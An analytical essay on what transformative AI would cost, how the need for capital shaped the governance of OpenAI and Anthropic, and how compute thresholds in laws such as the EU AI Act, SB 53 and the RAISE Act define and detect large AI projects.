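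According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's recalculation with measured growth rates moved it to 2030. Anthropic's accounts give some support to the investment part of the model. The company's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same half-year, its minimum purchase commitments for compute rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion, as Tom's Hardware reports. Some of that increase must come from investors' hopes for later systems, so it doesn't show how much investment partial automation brings by itself.

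### Estimates from other starting points

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), the computer scientist Boaz Barak supposed that a system as productive as people in many remote jobs would need 10 to 100 trillion parameters. Because a larger model needs proportionally more data, training cost grows with the square of its size. GPT-3 had roughly 0.1 trillion parameters and cost about $5 million to train, so a model with 10 trillion, 100 times as many, would cost 10,000 times as much, or $50 billion. One with 100 trillion would cost $5 trillion.

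Barak also estimated the cost of using the system. Keeping up with human speech takes about 10,000 tokens an hour, and he allowed 10 to 100 times as many for thinking and for choosing between several answers. For the 10-trillion-parameter model, this came to between $100 and $1,000 an hour.

Barak deliberately used 2022 prices, which are now out of date. The price per token has since fallen more than tenfold, which alone would bring his hourly cost down to the range of professional wages. The training cost of mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 also doesn't rise with the square of their total size. Barak thought a system that cost more than $100 billion to train might never get built. Four technology companies now plan to invest more than $700 billion in one year, though not in one model.

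Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated the growth of computing clusters in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the largest cluster to cost tens of billions of dollars and draw a gigawatt in 2026, and to cost over a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts by 2030. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 on a much smaller cluster, so the trillion-dollar figure isn't his estimate of what AGI would cost. His 2026 figure agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, but at that price per gigawatt, the 2030 cluster would cost $3.8 trillion.

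*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the most sceptical estimate. It estimates the probability that, by 2043, AI will be widely used and able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
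| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation, caution about AI, war, pandemics and depressions (five steps) don't prevent it | 38% |
| All of these | 0.4% |

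Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces a low number, but argue that every step is necessary. They consider the step about running costs the least likely. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. Renting enough chips to match that at $2 an hour each would cost $200,000 to $2 million an hour. They allow that AI might need 10,000 times less compute than the brain, or 10,000 times more.

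Agents now do some programming for far less than that. OpenAI's figures for its researchers imply an average of at least $38 per agent-hour at customer prices, if its spending and hours cover the same people. An agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, and programming is only one kind of work. Still, the figure makes it hard to believe that skilled mental work in general requires as much compute as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to the brain. Their doubts about robots and widespread use have held up better.

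### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to spend

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A company presentation from July put the figure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Part of the increase may come from a broader definition, since the later figure also covers "infrastructure". OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, so the July plan implies an average of about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030.

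Estimates of Anthropic's commitments varied more, because the first public version of its prospectus left the total blank. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that Reuters took its figure from an earlier, confidential version. Journalists at other outlets added up the individual deals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) counted fewer deals than Tom's Hardware did.

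| Count | Billions of dollars | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, September | At least 518 | Expected spending over a decade, about 80% of it payable whatever happens |
| Forlini | 542 to 567 | Deals worth 417 that start in 2026 or 2027, and 125 to 150 for later capacity |
| Tom's Hardware | 782 to 807 | Every deal with a stated amount, at its minimum, maximum or estimated value |
| Amended prospectus, 10 November | 900.9 | All purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute |

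Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows how the counts can diverge. It is worth up to $120.5 billion, but after the first months of 2027 either side can end it on 90 days' notice. It adds the full amount to a total of maximum values and very little to a total of what Anthropic must pay. Leases cause a similar problem, because the $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments excludes about $161 billion in rent for chips from Broadcom. (Forlini dates the $417 billion in deals to the end of 2025, which can't be right if minimum commitments were then only $55 billion.)

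The amended prospectus replaces all these estimates, but its total covers nearly two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The $451.6 billion is the better comparison with OpenAI's $856 billion, though it covers only signed contracts, while OpenAI's figure is a plan.

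### What could stop spending from growing

Revenue is the most immediate limit. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year. Compute took 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). To meet its commitments at that share, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's plan depends on revenue growing from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

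Anthropic's compute bills are also more certain than its income. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Amodei has said that Anthropic orders capacity for a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

Until revenue covers costs, investors and lenders have to make up the difference. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together with $26 billion from business partners, that would pay for about 18 months of compute at the coming year's rate. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

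The news site Forkast describes $71 billion of debt that doesn't appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. Separate companies borrow the money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' later value, so lenders rely partly on its credit instead of Anthropic's. The arrangement works as long as lenders trust Broadcom and old chips keep their value. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that investors are increasingly concerned about debt for data centres.

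Power and chips limit what the money can buy in a given year. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of delays to grid connections from permits, lawsuits and equipment shortages. In June 2026, the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. Developers can buy their own generators, and the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired ones. It is harder to find another source of chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's capacity but also compete with it, and Forlini notes that the prospectus warns they could serve their own needs first in a shortage.

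### A hundredfold uncertainty in compute

Suppose one forecaster thinks a transformative system would need 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods of late 2026, and another thinks it would need 10³⁰. At 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training run would cost $14 billion on the first estimate and $1.4 trillion on the second. But developers don't have to buy the compute immediately. The table shows when each run would become affordable, assuming that the largest affordable run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026.

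| What happens after 2026 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, chips 1.4-fold and spending 2.4-fold | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| The same, but spending on one run stays at $1 billion | Late 2028 | End of 2031 |
| Only chips improve | Late 2034 | Mid-2048 |

In the top row, the hundredfold uncertainty moves the date by only two years. The price rises less than sixfold, from about $2.7 billion to $15.5 billion, because waiting those two years removes most of the extra requirement. If the final run took a tenth of development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the $15.5 billion run would imply $155 billion of development compute. That is most of OpenAI's planned yearly spending for 2027 to 2030, which also has to cover serving its customers. In the bottom row, the same uncertainty moves the date by nearly 14 years.

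Estimates of the compute required differ by far more than a hundredfold. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year from 2020 to 2026, Cotra's short-horizon estimate of 10³¹ FLOP comes to about $19 billion at 2026 prices, and her long-horizon estimate to more than a thousand times the yearly output of the world economy. No argument so far settles which is closer. Astral Codex Ten argues that horizons of seconds are already too short and horizons of years unnecessary, citing METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. But METR tests trained models, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns how often a model gets feedback during training, and a model trained on short examples may still manage long tasks.

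None of these estimates establishes what transformative AI would cost. Most of the spread comes from the required compute, which varies by a factor of ten million within the neural network anchors depending on the horizon alone. The rate of algorithmic progress is the next largest source, since Cotra's error in forecasting it accounts for most of the 700-fold gap that opened in six years. Disagreement about what counts as transformative is harder to express as a factor, but adding robots and a $25 hourly limit to the definition can make a likely system very unlikely. The budget matters less than any of these, because going from a $1 billion training run to Cotra's cap of 1 per cent of US GDP would buy only about 300 times as much compute.

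## How the need for money shaped the companies that build AI

OpenAI's founders never had a reliable estimate of what AGI would cost, but they had to choose a kind of organisation that could pay for it. In 2015 they expected to need only a small part of $1 billion over the next few years. By 2025 the estimate had reached hundreds of billions of dollars, and the nonprofit they had started controlled a company with ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, set up a company from the start and tried to keep its investors from controlling it.

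### OpenAI on donations

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit so that it could do research without having to earn a return for anyone (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, but much less arrived. OpenAI (2024) later put its cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of which came from Musk. Microsoft and Google each added at least $50 million in computing credits and discounts.

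A small budget fit what the founders believed at the time. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that large computing clusters were worth having but less important than excellent researchers. By June 2017 Sutskever thought 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game *Dota 2*, and each experiment already used more than a thousand processor cores.

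A month later Sutskever proposed a budget for growing from 55 employees to 200 by January 2020 and from 600 GPUs to 5,000. The GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially after that, but he thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Ten billion dollars is over 70 times what donors ever gave OpenAI in cash, and a fifth of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

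OpenAI (2024) published these emails while Musk was suing it. They are good evidence of what the founders thought at the time, but OpenAI selected them and blacked out some passages.

### The fight over control

By the summer of 2017, Musk, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but not on who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote in an email that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his share of the votes to fall to a quarter as the board grew to 16 people. Sutskever and Brockman replied that his terms could leave him with absolute control over AGI, whatever he intended now. Musk broke off the talks the same day.

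The founders then looked at other ways to raise money. Musk suggested merging with Tesla, which by OpenAI's account would have immediately given it a budget of a billion dollars, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla. The founders also considered selling a cryptocurrency, which Musk refused to support. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the wealthy people he had spoken to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, but he also wanted it to have 900 employees by the end of 2020.

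Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI has since said that its founders had calculated a similar figure in 2017 and doubted that a nonprofit could raise it. The emails support this account of the founders' beliefs, but they can't show whether a nonprofit could have raised the money.

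### Capped profits and the first product

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors also had to sign an agreement that the company's mission came before their returns. OpenAI estimated at the time that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. It raised over $100 million in the first round and another $1 billion from Microsoft.

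The new company had about 100 employees and planned to develop technology rather than products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. That plan lasted about a year. According to OpenAI's later account, it built its first product to raise capital, because by 2020 investors needed to see that the technology could bring in revenue before AGI.

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, by then the chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, other investors and employees who held equity pressed the directors to take him back. They reinstated him after five days, and two of the three remaining directors who had voted to fire him resigned. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its investors and employees.

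### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI argued that it had to raise more money than it had imagined, and that people investing that much wanted ordinary shares. It planned to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the company's shares and do charitable work.

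The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that OpenAI's original recapitalization plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control but still sought to raise the money. It estimated in May 2025 that making its services widely available would require hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

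OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, which ended the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then owned 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, arguing that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether it did depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns, because the caps would have limited only the total that investors and employees could take.

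| OpenAI's lifetime payout to its owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if it is enormously successful. The table leaves out later share sales, which reduce the Foundation's 26 per cent stake, and a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The critics' argument depends on OpenAI's expectation in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it would bring in far more than it owed its investors.

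The Foundation kept strong formal powers. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the Foundation can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. But the Foundation's board may choose to give up the shares that carry its powers if it gives California 21 days' notice. The people who oversee the company are also mostly the people who direct it, because all but one of the Foundation's directors joined the company's board, and OpenAI promised only that one more would leave the company's board within a year.

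Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The firing of Altman is a partial counterexample, but on balance the episode supports Weissman's view because the firing was reversed. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, thinks how OpenAI uses the new structure may matter more than the legal terms.

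A court has not settled the question either. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, but it did so because he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The jurors cleared Microsoft for the same reason, according to the Daily Journal. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* takes the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose.

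### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on. It controls its investors' influence through five classes of shares, described in its October 2026 prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
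| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can replace directors until a majority of the board is willing to.

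According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four of the seven can therefore outvote every other shareholder on general matters, although the founders together own only about 10 per cent of the company.

Anthropic shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price of $83, before falling to about $99. The public bought roughly 7 per cent of the shares outstanding and gained almost no say in the company's decisions.

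It is less clear how independent the Trust would be in a dispute with the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trustees look more like experts in good governance than in AI safety. That is one commentator's judgement, and the Trust has not publicly opposed the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is using an exemption from the usual Nasdaq rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

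### Investors who sell the computing

Anthropic's largest business partners own a good deal of its stock and have few votes, but they influence it in other ways. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and holds roughly 9 per cent of Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has in turn promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon by 2036, $114.5 billion from Google by 2033 and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity.

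Critics call such deals circular because an investor's money can come back to it as sales. Amazon's investment could fund only part of what Anthropic is due to spend with it. Amazon has offered up to another $15 billion, which would bring its total investment to $33 billion. Even if Anthropic spent all of that on Amazon's computing, it would need at least $77 billion from other sources to pay for the rest.

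The three cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers, and these sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales, according to a Reuters calculation in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They probably keep more now. Fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 35 cents for each dollar that Anthropic earned through the cloud companies, though other partners received some of that money.

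Anthropic also warns investors that these companies compete with it, can see its prices and could favour their own models. Non-voting shares don't stop a supplier from keeping its chips for itself, but having several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, because any supplier that did so would lose sales to the others. Almost all of the $26 billion that business partners invested alongside the listing came from companies that make chips or rent them out, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC.

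In its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which made it easier for OpenAI to take money from Microsoft's rivals. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Companies that sell computing or chips thus provided about two-thirds of the round.

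### Raising money without a product

Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without selling anything. Sutskever and his co-founders said in 2024 that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that the company's gap in research compute with larger companies is smaller than it looks, because they use much of their compute to serve customers.

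The $3 billion the company has raised would have covered about seven months of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. It would cover three weeks of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, an unknown part of which goes to serving customers. Having no customers spares the company pressure to release products early, but it also leaves the company without revenue, so it must keep showing progress to persuade investors, who want a return too.

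### What universities can still build

Universities have neither customers nor investors for this work, and by June 2017 that had begun to matter, according to Sutskever. Until shortly before then, a company with a large cluster could run more experiments than a university but not much bigger ones, and he thought the extra experiments were not a great advantage. Then engineers learned to combine hundreds of GPUs in one run, so they could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had therefore become 10 to 100 times larger.

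Universities still have far less computing power than companies. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies had 80 per cent of the computing power in large AI clusters, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Governments and universities shared the rest. Apertus, which Swiss universities trained on a national supercomputer, is among the largest academic models. At rental prices, its training cost about a thirtieth of the estimated training cost of GPT-4.5.

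Academics can still invent methods, test small models and study larger ones whose weights are public. But if a new method's advantage appears only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, a university may need a company's help to measure it.

### Whether the need for money weakens safety

Critics' best-known evidence comes from Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work and said when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do. Leike's departure is weaker evidence against commercial AI in general, because he moved to Anthropic, which also depends on selling its models. He had called for culture change at OpenAI, and he evidently thought a company could raise money and still take safety seriously.

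Anthropic makes the stronger claim that "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing" in its prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The argument is that the most capable models have dangers that weaker ones lack, which people can study only with access to those models, and that rivals pay more attention to a successful company than to a poor one. The first part is plausible, though access doesn't require owning the company that built the model. The second is harder to support. OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent Google's DeepMind from controlling AGI, and people who had helped to found or run OpenAI later started Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. These new developers may have set an example for their rivals, but they also increased the competition to build AI.

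On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems, and that more money "only strengthens our resolve", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His claim about resolve is impossible to check, but the company's finances suggest that it has room to slow down. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $105 billion more in November. Even with no revenue, that would cover its compute commitments for more than two years, though not its salaries. The founders and the Trust also have enough votes to order a pause against shareholders' wishes, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable work, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

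Anthropic could therefore afford a pause, but may not want one while its rivals continue. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to competitors unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. If he is right, competition is a bigger obstacle to a pause than shareholders are, and changing one company's structure can't remove it.

OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case of a safeguard surviving the need for capital. OpenAI had proposed to end its nonprofit's control because investors wanted a conventional company. After two state officials objected, the nonprofit kept control, and investors put in $122 billion five months later. At least some of what OpenAI had presented as necessary to raise money was therefore negotiable.

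## What the scale of projects means for regulation and detection

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could change OpenAI's plans because OpenAI was a large, registered company that needed their consent. Most proposals for regulating advanced AI are based on the assumption that the projects that matter will stay as large and easy to find. If ten people could build a dangerous system in a rented office, a government would have to look for them among thousands of ordinary software companies.

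### Why large projects are easier to regulate

The usual argument has four steps:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a large skilled staff.
2. Few organisations can pay for all this, and they depend on the same few suppliers.
3. A government can therefore identify these organisations, measure the size of their projects and cut off the chips of any that break the rules.
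4. A project with a few dozen chips needs no special supplier or power connection, so none of this works on it.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defend the middle steps by comparing compute with data, algorithms and talent on four properties. Large clusters are easy to detect. Officials can keep chips away from someone, which they can hardly do with an algorithm that anyone can copy. They can also count chips and operations. The supply chain is very concentrated, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and do not rate the other three inputs high on any of them.

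They also put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90 per cent. Chip design has become less concentrated, since Anthropic also runs Claude on chips designed by Google and Amazon. But TSMC makes those chips as well as Nvidia's, so the argument still holds.

The assumptions used earlier to price a training run also show how visible it would be. For a run of *F* FLOP that lasts *T* seconds, on chips that each achieve *s* FLOP a second, the number of chips is:

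$$N = \frac{F}{s \times T}$$

The table uses *s* = 4 × 10¹⁴ and *T* = 100 days. Each installed chip costs $30,000 and draws at most about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Size of run | Chips | Maximum power | Price of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4.5 megawatts | $87 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 45 megawatts | $870 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 450 megawatts | $8.7 billion |

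A 4.5-megawatt site looks like any other small data centre, whereas a 450-megawatt site is hard to hide from the local grid operator. But a developer can make its site easier to hide by training more slowly. Spreading the 10²⁶ run over a year instead of 100 days would require only about 8,000 chips and 12 megawatts. A company racing its rivals can't easily accept that delay, but someone who wants one particular dangerous capability might.

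One could instead regulate how people use AI, as most product law does. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but doubt they are enough. Running a copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it, people can share or steal the weights, and a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before its release.

The proposals from Sastry and colleagues range from modest to drastic. Cloud companies could check who their largest customers are and report very large training runs. Governments could keep an international register of AI chips. Manufacturers could limit how many chips people can connect, or build clusters that start a large run only when several parties approve it. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which proposals would be desirable, and some of the proposals need fundamental research first.

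### How laws define a large project

A law that covers only large AI projects needs a numerical threshold, and legislators have based thresholds on training compute, training cost and developer revenue. At the 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar used earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $140 million.

| Law | What it counts | Main duties | Who falls outside |
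|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Cheap but capable models, unless the European Commission designates them |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million for the run | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly audit | Smaller models, including dangerous specialised ones |
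| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million of revenue | Transparency and incident reports; published safety framework for large developers | Models below the line; developers without large sales escape the extra duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same two tests | Transparency reports; published safety protocols for large developers | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same two tests | Transparency and incident reports; yearly independent audits for large developers | The same |

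The European threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities that worry the Commission, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold that has them. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests but is below the threshold, because its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (six operations per active parameter per token, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens).

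Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a training cost of $100 million, so larger and larger training runs would have escaped it as computing got cheaper. If chips do 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today but about 3.8 × 10²⁶ in five years.

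The three state laws all use 10²⁶ FLOP. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the same figure appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

California's SB 53 came first, in 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it counts fine-tuning toward its compute threshold and gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. New York's act, as signed in December 2025, gave them 72 hours. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists a 72-hour limit for Illinois too, with 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's main addition is a requirement for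 yearly audits. Both the Illinois law and the amended New York act take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). JD Supra notes that the act also covered models distilled from a larger one and exempted universities doing academic research. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

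The change matters most for a developer with investors but no customers. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion and sells nothing. If it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and made it available in New York, it would have to publish a transparency report, like every frontier developer, but would be exempt from the extra duties for large ones. Under the original test, it would have become a large developer once it spent $100 million on such models. Revenue is easier to verify, though, because companies already report it to tax authorities, whereas outsiders can't easily check what a training run cost.

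The laws do not cover most of the industry. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the developer is based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets this as covering nearly every major frontier developer in the world.

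### A developer just below the line

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year and trains its best model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The final training run costs about $115 million. If that is a tenth of its spending on development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the developer spends about $1.15 billion on R&D compute.

None of the three state laws applies to the developer. Its revenue is four times their threshold, but that threshold matters only once a developer has trained a frontier model. SB 1047 would not have covered the run either, because the run exceeds the bill's dollar threshold but not its compute threshold. Only the European rules apply, and they would still apply to a run a seventh of the size.

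If the developer later used another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for post-training with reinforcement learning, SB 53 would count that compute, and the total would exceed the threshold. Failed runs and experiments with other models don't count, however much compute they use. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts. The EU AI Act's preamble includes it, but SB 53 has no explicit rule for distilled models. A developer that trained its model on the outputs of someone else's larger model could therefore stay well below SB 53's threshold with a model nearly as capable.

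If the danger lies in one finished model, the laws are right to ignore experiments, and this is not a loophole. But development spending better indicates what the organisation could train next year and whether it can afford an audit. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan therefore argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that regulators should cover companies according to their total spending on AI research. A threshold of $1 billion would include the developer in this example. Companies would also find it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting the work into smaller runs, though they could still argue about which spending counts as research.

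### Finding projects that nobody declares

Laws of this kind rely on developers to report their own projects. A developer that doesn't want to report has to get chips, power and people without attracting attention.

A covert project can get chips through smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is only about 5,000 chips, so most of the smuggling was probably still undetected.

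If one buyer put all 140,000 smuggled chips in a single cluster, it could do a training run of nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The chips more likely end up with many buyers, and bringing them together would make them easier to find. Smuggling therefore shows that large numbers of chips get past export controls, but not that anyone can build a frontier cluster in secret.

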